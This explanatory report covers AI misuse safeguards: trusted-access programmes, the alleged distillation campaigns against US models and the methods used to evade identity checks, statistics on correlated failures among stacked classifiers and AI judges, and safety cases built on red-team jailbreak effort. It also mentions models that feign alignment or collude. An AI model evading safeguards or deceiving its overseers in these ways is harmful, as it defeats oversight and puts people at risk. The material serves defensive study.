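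By late November 2026 the cybersecurity programme was called Daybreak and had two levels of approval, Blue and Red. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most security teams for work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix has worked. Red covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and research into new flaws. With a few exceptions, only organisations can get it. The table shows what each level changes for some of the models.

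| Model | Ordinary account | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
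| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI generally asks for more evidence before it relaxes the safeguards on a newer model. This fits the idea that a barrier should depend on what the model can do, but it also means someone with Blue approval gets no extra help from the newest models.

Applicants describe their organisation, its security expertise and their planned work. OpenAI weighs this along with proof of identity, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals must be at least 18, and OpenAI checks their subscription, identity verification and whether they have set up strong account protection and hardware security keys. The keys matter because anyone who takes over an approved account gets its privileges. Even after approval, the model's refusals are not reduced until an administrator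 enables this, and customers may not pass their access on to anyone else.

Biology has stricter entry requirements. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, which must prove their identity and show that the research fits their mission. OpenAI asks about channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. These measures guard against malicious employees, whom a check on the institution would miss. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse, and OpenAI can suspend its access at any time without a refund.

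OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for the life sciences, to a smaller group. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations with business agreements can request access, and academic laboratories at American universities have a separate plan. OpenAI also funds access for approved developers building defences against biological threats, such as tools for modelling epidemics.

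### Lost privacy and excluded researchers

These checks require users to give up some privacy. Users provide proof of identity and details of their work, and the provider then monitors what they do. Daybreak approval does not include Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store a customer's requests and answers. A security company that uses the programme may therefore leave a record of unrepaired flaws on OpenAI's servers, and attackers would have reason to steal that record.

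The checks also favour people who work for large institutions. An independent biologist can't apply for the biology programme, and a freelance security tester can't normally get Red. A small laboratory may have no one to put in charge of insider threats. University laboratories outside the United States can't use the academic plan for GPT-Rosalind, so they would need a business agreement. Wybitul concedes that access controls will reduce privacy and create unequal access, and hopes that better verification methods will ease both problems.

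OpenAI both sells the product and decides who qualifies to use it. It says that buying a subscription or signing a contract doesn't guarantee access, which helps. But it still has a commercial reason to approve a large customer and little reason to spend hours checking a student. Third parties could do the checking, as Wybitul proposes. A shared credential would also save researchers from qualifying separately with each provider.

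Some of the people who can't get approval will turn to an open-weight model. If it is good enough for their work, the provider loses a legitimate user, and an attacker can make the same switch. Access controls therefore protect mainly the abilities that open models don't yet have. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that the controls stop working once capable models are widely available, which is too strong while the best hosted models are still ahead.

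### Reviewing accounts and suspending them

Zhuo and colleagues also point out that screening works poorly when the harm comes from a series of actions that each look innocent. An AI agent that maps a network, reads a configuration file and tests a password may be working for the network's owner or for an intruder. The provider is more likely to be able to tell which if it reviews the whole session, and more likely still if it knows who the customer is and which systems the customer is authorized to test.

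A review can come too late, since the user already has the earlier answers. Suspending the account prevents further answers, but only if the user can't easily open a new account. If signing up takes only an email address, a suspended user may be back within minutes. Under the biology programme, a suspended organisation would need a new legal identity and research record to return. Identity checks therefore make suspension more effective, although they don't screen what people ask.

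### Training a rival model on permitted answers

All these controls are meant to stop dangerous answers, so they can miss distillation, in which a developer collects thousands or millions of a rival model's good answers and fine-tunes its own model to imitate them. The answers can be harmless ones about programming, mathematics or law, which a classifier trained to recognise weapons questions would not normally block.

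*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September, accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from leading American models since at least late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and the agencies say the Chinese government probably knew what they were doing. According to the agencies, distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, and DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had obtained this way.

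Most of the alleged methods got round identity checks and account reviews. The companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, through resellers whose systems hide details about the user, and through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which get round the American companies' geographic restrictions. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions. If a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The advisory also describes fraudulent accounts, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

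The advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the source models it lists include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. This inconsistency doesn't refute the main allegation, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies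 on this pretext, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and it isn't illegal in itself. The advisory also says distillation can be legitimate, and objects to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the providers' terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

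Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that Chinese researchers often describe the practice openly. In one 2024 project, a university team selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. A project of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several.

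The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in government tests. If the allegation is true, some of the skill of a closely guarded hosted model is now in a model without those guards, and nobody had to steal weights or ask for anything dangerous to put it there. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that even harmless-looking answers from a protected model can help restore harmful capabilities in another model.

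The agencies recommend that providers look for accounts that use far more than expected for their subscription, or that run at full capacity as soon as they are opened. They also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, because a campaign that looks small to each of them may be obvious in their combined records. Sharing records would catch more distillation, but it would also spread information about honest customers to more companies.

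Another recommendation is that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. The advisory reports that the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such measures. A legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation probably would not check, and might unknowingly rely on a worse answer. If the provider refused to answer instead, the customer would at least know that something was wrong.

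## Measuring whether stacked layers fail together

Providers of hosted models usually run several of these protections at once, so that one layer can stop an attack that another lets through. An extra layer helps less if it misses the same attacks as the existing layers.

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. The share of attacks that gets past all three is:

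0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Designers still multiply the layers' failure rates to estimate the chance that an attack will beat all of them. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) uses this reasoning for the seven layers it proposes for government chatbots. Patil allows for some correlation but still expects layering to cut successful attacks by a factor of ten to a hundred. In a simulation, four of the layers together missed about 27% of the attacks.

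### One shared weakness

Now suppose that 2% of attacks beat all three layers for one shared reason, such as a writing style that none of their training examples covered. This is a common-cause failure. Each layer's total miss rate is still 10%, so testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem. If *q* is each layer's miss rate on the other 98% of attacks, then:

0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.10, so *q* = 0.08 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.0816

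If the layers are independent on that 98%, the share of attacks that gets past all three is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205, or 2.05%

This is about 20 times the original 0.1%. A fourth layer with the same weakness and the same miss rate barely helps:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816⁴ ≈ 0.0200, or 2.00%

Adding more such layers can't bring the figure below 2%. A fourth layer that also missed 10% of attacks but didn't share the weakness would cut it to about 0.2%.

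Attackers can also try more than once. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

At 2.05% per try, it is about 87%. Suspending the account after ten tries reduces these figures to 1% and 19%, provided the attacker can't easily open another. The calculation assumes that each try is drawn independently from the same mix of attacks, but real tries are not independent. Repeating a failed attack unchanged gains little, while an attacker who learns from failures succeeds more often than calculated. An attack that exploits a weakness the layers share will also probably work again, and other people can copy it.

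### Programs that failed on the same inputs

People doubted that failure rates could simply be multiplied before language models existed. In the 1980s, engineers were starting to use N-version programming in aircraft and railway signalling. In this method, several people or teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the computer compares the answers and typically accepts the majority's. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a test of whether such programs fail independently.

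Researchers had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. Knight and Leveson's reported test statistic implies that independent programs would have done so on only about 126. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

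The common faults the researchers examined affected programs from both universities, so one school's teaching did not explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

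Knight and Leveson tested one small program and concluded only that N-version systems might be less reliable than the theory predicted. They did not claim that the method was useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

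There is a general explanation for such results, which the researchers Eckhardt and Lee had worked out shortly before. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. Let *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) be the chances that two layers miss a particular attack *x*. Even if the layers are independent on each attack, over all attacks:

chance that both miss = average of *a* × average of *b* + covariance of *a* and *b*

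The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. For example, suppose both layers miss 1% of easy attacks and 19% of hard ones, and half of all attacks are hard. Each layer misses 10% overall, so multiplying the two rates would imply that both miss 1%. The true figure is (0.01² + 0.19²) ÷ 2, or 1.8%. This can happen without a common flaw if some attacks are difficult for both layers.

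*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entrance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs.

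Ron and colleagues still recommend the method, because taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounts for 218 of the 387, and the other two programs could usually outvote it. Voting did not remove the shared mistake, and the worst group of three failed 419 times, barely fewer than the 429 failures of a single program at the 95th percentile. As in the calculation with the 2% weakness, redundancy worked well against individual errors but poorly against shared ones.

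### Rules and AI judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured whether layers that check AI agents' actions fail together. An agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database or publish a password with one command, so some companies check each action before it runs. Yang tested a rule layer, which compares each action's text with 174 patterns, and four AI judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review.

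The data were 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which the layers should have blocked. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because it often named the threat.

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and Opus and Haiku each missed 10.5%. If failures were independent, the rule layer and Opus would both miss about eight of the same actions, and they missed seven. Haiku and Opus would both miss about six of the same actions, but they missed 29.

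Yang used two main measures of dependence. One is the correlation *φ*, which is 0 when misses are independent and 1 when two layers miss exactly the same cases:

*φ* = (*P* − *p*₁*p*₂) ÷ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' miss rates and *P* is the rate at which both miss. For Haiku and Opus, *φ* is about 0.43. The other measure converts the joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

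*n* = ln *P* ÷ ln *g*

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, *n* is ln 0.0518 ÷ ln 0.1054, or 1.32, so the two judges were equivalent to about one and a third independent layers. For two layers that always failed together, *n* would be 1, or a little more if one missed more than the other.

These figures count a request for human review as a catch. GPT-5.5 requested review for 47 of the dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if someone is available to review them and 9.8% if not. Changing how these requests are counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The table uses the stricter count, which treats them as misses.

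| Layers | Dangerous actions that none stopped (of 560) | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The rule layer combined with any one judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges combined without it. Misses were significantly correlated between every pair of judges, but not between the rule layer and any judge. Combining judges from different companies was little better than combining judges from the same company. Yang also tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three data sets, and together with GPT-5.5 it was worth only 1.26 layers.

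A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added to the stack. Yang extended the rule layer with patterns for cloud services, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. However, the new patterns caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed, so they made no difference to the stack.

### Where the near-independence may not hold

Yang's actions came from fixed lists, and nobody adapted them to get past the layers. An attacker who knows the rules' patterns can write an action that matches none of them, then concentrate on getting past the judge. The near-independence of rules and judges therefore applies to ordinary variation in dangerous actions, and an attack aimed at both layers could succeed much more often.

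The rules also have to cover the kinds of actions being checked. The rule layer missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which the standard rules did not cover. Its errors may still be fairly independent of a judge's, but such a layer lets through about half of the dangerous actions the judge misses.

All three data sets came from the project that built the rule layer, and Yang wrote that project's reports. The project had added rules after seeing failures in one of the sets, although going back to the older rules barely changed the dependence. On 558 risky commands that another team had collected, every layer missed most cases. The pairs of rules and a judge were only about halfway between total dependence and independence, so the earlier impression that they fail independently did not hold up. They were still less dependent than the pairs of judges,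 which were much closer to total dependence.

Yang also tried to show that the rules and judges were independent, a stronger claim than finding no correlation, but the test did not show this. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data fit anything from a negative link to a tenfold increase in the odds that one layer misses when the other does. All five layers missed together in only two cases, far too few to estimate how well the full stack works. Yang also could not tell how much of the dependence between judges came from some cases being hard, as estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

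Even the identity of the layers was uncertain. When Yang requested one version of Opus, the service supplied a different one for 50 of 112 batches, and usually only a log of each call showed the substitution. A provider that buys a judge from another company could likewise not know which model is in its stack.

### Seven layers around one model

Yang compares these results with an earlier version of *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026). That study concerns chatbots, and its attacks do adapt. The researchers put seven defences around Vicuna, a small open-weight model with weak refusals, and ran an automated attack that was given the identity of the defence it faced. The defences included text filters, a separate classifier called a guard model, and two probes that read the protected model's activations.

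Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 74% of 100 harmful requests. The guard model cut this to 3% and one other defence cut it to 65%, while the remaining five made no clear difference. A different kind of automated attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

Without the guard, pairs of defences had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations don't by themselves show that the defences share weaknesses, because when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the undefended model, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of defences was clearly above that level. Most of the correlation came from some requests being easier than others to get the model to answer, even without any defences.

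This weakens one of Yang's comparisons. Yang describes the judges' correlations as similar in size to the 0.30 to 0.75 reported in the earlier version. In the revised study, correlations of that size don't show that the defences share a flaw. Yang's judges faced no automated search, so the same control doesn't apply to them directly, but difficult cases may explain much of their dependence too.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the assembled stack. With the guard removed, the attack beat all six remaining defences on 57% of attempts. The share of requests on which every defence had failed when tested alone predicted 47%. Multiplying the attack's success rates against each defence would have predicted only 14%, partly because each rate already reflects the model's own refusals, so multiplying counts them six times.

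Stacking also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Vicuna refused 8% of a harmless set on its own and 83% with all seven defences. These included 23 of the 100 requests that no single defence had caused it to refuse, because some defences change the text or activations that others process. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only two small models, so the exact figures probably don't apply to a leading commercial system. Still, a provider that measures each layer's refusals of harmless requests separately and adds them up could make the same mistake as one that multiplies the layers' miss rates.

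### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. With ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

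No experiment could confirm the lower figure. To show with 95% confidence that a stack fails less than once in 1,000 attacks, a tester needs about 3,000 attacks without a success, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For one in ten billion, the tester would need about 30 billion. Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when failure rates are extremely low.

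Dung and Mai therefore used argument to look for shared causes of failure. They considered seven techniques, including training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, debates between models, and direct changes to a model's internal representations, and asked whether any of seven conditions could make each one fail. The last column of the table, which covers misuse by people, is not from their analysis.

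| Condition | Techniques at risk (of seven) | Relevance to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | 2, and 1 unclear | High, since every barrier costs money or usefulness |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4, and 1 unclear | Some, since tests of older models may no longer apply |
| The model pretends to share its developers' goals | 4 | Low |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3, and 1 unclear | Low, unless one model screens another |
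| Fine-tuning on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | High, if attackers can fine-tune |
| Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it | 4 | Some, since raters must recognise harmful answers |
| Training generalises in dangerous ways | 6 | High, since jailbreaks exploit gaps in refusal training |

The techniques that developers can most easily add to current models have nearly the same weaknesses. Training on human ratings is at risk from five of the conditions, and training on AI ratings from the same five plus collusion. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on such techniques alone is dangerous. They would often prefer a less reliable technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the techniques already in use.

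That advice applies to misuse, and so does the comparison of human and AI ratings, since developers use both kinds of rating for refusal training. A developer that uses both should not count them as two layers. Most of the remaining analysis concerns a different danger, an AI system that causes catastrophic harm by pursuing its own goals. All seven techniques also work through a model's training or design. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring and governance controls, which would include most extrinsic barriers, but suggest they are promising additions because they are so different from the seven techniques.

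Dung and Mai filled in their table by judgement rather than measurement. "At risk" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a given condition, so two techniques with the same entry might fail 5% and 95% of the time. The table is also inconsistent with the text about a technique in which a human splits tasks into parts for AI systems to solve. Dung and Mai write that it may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as not at risk from either. They call the analysis exploratory, and it is more useful as a list of things to test than as an estimate of risk.

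### Pairing an intrinsic layer with an extrinsic one

Yang's results show that the failures of two extrinsic layers can be close to independent or strongly dependent, depending on how the layers reach their decisions. The rule layer matches text patterns, which is very different from asking a language model, so its failures overlapped less with a judge's than two judges' failures did with each other. The results don't test whether an intrinsic layer and an extrinsic one fail more independently than two layers of the same kind, because the rule layer and the judges are all extrinsic.

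Ghanem makes a similar argument about companies. Two organisations may be legally and financially separate and still build their checks on the same model or the same public data. Independence therefore has to be measured for each pair of layers, because an organisation chart can't establish it. Ghanem calls the larger claim, that AI systems which build, defend and test software fail together, a hypothesis.

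The closest evidence on an intrinsic–extrinsic pair comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed's second model, Llama-2, which has much stronger refusal training than Vicuna. Without any extra defence, the attack succeeded on only 15% of attempts. The guard model blocked about 96% of the attack prompts, so if its misses were independent of Llama-2's, about two of 300 attempts should have got past both, and four did. That result is compatible with independence, but also with substantial dependence.

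Two other defences on Llama-2 are more informative. One of the probes blocked 64% of a shared set of attack prompts but hardly reduced the number of successful attacks, because almost all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A simple statistical filter blocked only 37% of the same prompts, but these included many that would have succeeded. Both are extrinsic layers around the same refusal training, and the filter added more protection despite its lower block rate. The probe reads the protected model's own activations, so it may have reacted to much the same signs of harm as the refusals did, though this is only a guess. On Vicuna, however, the filter blocked almost nothing.

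When both layers are intrinsic, the main worry is fine-tuning, because an attacker with the weights and suitable data may be able to undo refusal training and unlearning in one operation. Researchers have mostly measured these effects separately, but O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering together with circuit breaking and found that a combined attack can defeat the combined defence.

Identity checks plausibly complement refusals because they don't depend on what the user types. A prompt that fools both the model and a classifier doesn't prove that its author works at a laboratory. But providers can make the two layers dependent by giving approved users fewer refusals, as OpenAI does in its trusted access programmes. A criminal who takes over an approved account then gets past the identity check and also faces fewer refusals. Nobody has published joint miss rates for identity checks and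 refusals, or for weight security and any other layer.

Providers could measure some of these pairs themselves. In normal use, a stack stops processing a request once one layer blocks it, so the provider never learns what the later layers would have done. In a test, the provider can run every layer on every attack, and also try each attack on the model with no extra layers, as Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend. The results would show which layers catch attacks that the others miss. The provider would still have to attack the assembled stack, because layers that look complementary in these results may interfere with each other when run together.

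## Assessing the whole system, one attack route at a time

Whether a model is safe enough to offer depends on how often attacks get past its layers of safeguards, but also on how many people would try to misuse it, how long they would persist, and whether they could get the same help elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues try to model the number of attackers and how long they would persist as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

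Their hypothetical developer offers a hosted AI assistant that, without protections, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer argues that its protections keep the expected harm below a threshold it has set in advance, since it can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of an attack. A red team (people hired to play the attacker) then tries to get the protected model to answer these requests. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model gives). The developer also records how long each tester spent getting past the protections, and plots requests fulfilled against time.

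The testers should be better at this than real novices, so that any error in the results overstates the danger. They may tackle the requests in any order, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets. Some are contractors and others are members of the public competing for bounties. The developer pays for successful attacks, drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, and avoids testers who own shares in the company, since they would gain from a release.

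Repeatedly banning testers would waste their time, so the developer lets them continue and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust it for methods that are illegal to test. The developer also patches the model after every three fulfilled requests, or every 24 hours if that comes sooner. The experts assume that a real novice could use at most three answers a day, but without the patches a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list in an afternoon.

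Hours of human effort may be a poor measure if attackers can automate the search. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an automated red-teaming method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty hunters combined. The comparison covered bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. A novice probably has no such system, but someone who does could sell the jailbreaks it finds.

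### From effort to risk

The developer next estimates how much the extra effort would reduce the number of successful attacks. For any version of the model:

risk = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*t*)

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The average is over the times that different attackers are willing to spend. The added risk is the risk with the protected model minus the risk if the developer had not released it. (In the paper's formula for the second of these, the success curve is the one for the unprotected model. This must be a misprint, since the added risk could then never be positive.)

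The red team's results enter through one equation:

*s*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*)

The chance of success is *u* with the unprotected model and *s* with the protected one. An attacker makes *Q* requests per day and needs *E*(*r*) extra time to get *r* requests past the protections. The attacker therefore makes the same progress as with the unprotected model, but later.

Suppose an attacker would make three requests a day to an unprotected model, and getting each one past the protections takes an extra 16 hours. A day's progress then takes three days, so the attacker gets as far in 90 days with the protected model as in 30 days with the unprotected one. The chances of success in the table are invented.

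| How long the attacker persists | Share of attempts | Success without the model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 360 days | 10% | 5% | 30% | 12% |

With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.08 without the model, 0.72 with the unprotected model and 0.18 with the protected one. The protections cut the risk added by the model from 0.64 successful attacks a year to 0.10. The 10% of attackers who persist for a year account for two-thirds of the successes against the protected model, so the result depends heavily on how many such people there are, which nobody can measure directly.

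The added risk in the equation should also have a minimum of zero. If the protections were extremely slow to get past, the equation would produce a lower chance of success with the model than without it. A real attacker would instead give up on the model and use a search engine.

### When the developer has to act

Risk can rise after release, because many more people are looking for jailbreaks and one of them may publish an effective one. The developer therefore keeps the red team working for as long as the model is in service. If risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the protections or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

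Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily, then tested it in a simulation where a universal jailbreak appears, the protections stop working completely, and attackers continue from wherever they had got to. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because an attack still needs weeks or months of work after the model starts to help. A month would be too long for attacks that take a few days, which they leave as an open problem. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes widely known.

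### What the argument takes for granted

The risk calculation depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

- Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of work.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The model affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes.
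- Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected model.
- They make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

Independence is probably the hardest assumption to defend, because attackers share jailbreaks. The assumption about time is also doubtful, since an assistant that made an attack look feasible could tempt people who would not otherwise have tried one.

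The wider argument also requires that the requests represent what real attackers would ask, that the model behave the same way in tests as in use, and that no other kind of attack push the risk above the threshold. The protections must stay in place too, and for this the developer relies partly on its own commitments and partly on a judgement that no outsider "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards".

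That last judgement covers stolen weights in a single line. It is reasonable for a novice, who could not break into a leading AI company. But a novice might get a copy of the weights from a more capable thief. The red team's curves would then be irrelevant, because they measure the effort of getting past the hosted model's protections.

### NIST's draft and the risk reports of 2026

The American standards agency NIST takes a broader view but does not calculate risk. Its draft guidance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets seven voluntary objectives for developers: identify the risk, plan for it, protect the model from unauthorised access if necessary, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse, and disclose what they have done. Protecting the weights is therefore a separate objective, and the draft gives cloud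 companies a part in it.

The draft also gives reasons to be cautious about a calculation like the one above. A developer can't easily imitate a real attacker's skills and resources, and for some weapons a realistic test would be dangerous or unethical. Results on one task may not carry over to another that looks similar. Many attacks also need materials, equipment and ways to spread the harm, so controls on those may matter more than the model does. The draft covers only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. It was written partly to carry out an executive order that President Trump rescinded the same month, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*.

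Developers now publish their own arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case on misaligned models claim by claim, much like a safety case, but grades its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the report for covering both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given other developers' models, but found it odd that the core threats left out cyberattacks.

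Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of sufficiently capable models give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. According to GovAI, Anthropic does not commit to doing this unconditionally, but it commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

These arguments concern models that need safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, judges that the company's newest model at the time could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic released the model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.1 and, with looser safeguards, to approved users as Claude Mythos 5.1. A single estimate for "the hosted model" would therefore hide a difference between the two versions.

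When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it considered several ways attackers might get around its protections: finding their own universal jailbreak, getting an unpublished one from somebody else, exploiting the exemptions for trusted users, or stealing the weights. It judged all of these unlikely. It also said that its protection was weaker against threats for which a small amount of help is enough, a gap that Clymer and colleagues also leave open.

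### Three routes to the same capability

Nuclear analysts would draw these possibilities as separate routes. The IAEA's 2012 project did this for the ways a state might acquire or divert bomb material, and PR&PP also works route by route. For an AI model, three routes matter most:

1. **The hosted model.** The attacker has to get past identity checks, classifiers and refusals while the provider watches the account.
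2. **Stolen weights.** The attacker has to defeat weight security and then undo the intrinsic barriers.
3. **An open-weight model of similar ability.** The attacker downloads it and has only the intrinsic barriers to undo.

The chance that an attack succeeds along one route is the product of the chances of getting past each layer. Each of these must be the chance for attackers who have already beaten the earlier layers. Otherwise, a common-cause failure will make the route look safer than it is. The chances for different routes should not be multiplied together, because an attacker needs only one route to work.

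Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 0.001 chance of getting the dangerous capability from the hosted model. The attacker has a 0.01 chance of stealing the weights and, after stealing them, a 0.9 chance of undoing the intrinsic barriers, so the theft route has a chance of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The open-weight route requires no theft, so its chance is 0.9. These are the chances of getting the capability, not of carrying out an attack with it.

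The table shows what several improvements would do. In the tamper-resistance row, the chance of undoing the intrinsic barriers falls from 0.9 to 0.3 on both routes where those barriers matter.

| Improvement | Hosted model | Stolen weights | Open-weight model | Easiest route | Easiest route if no such open-weight model exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
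| Classifier ten times better | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Weight security ten times better | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.001 |
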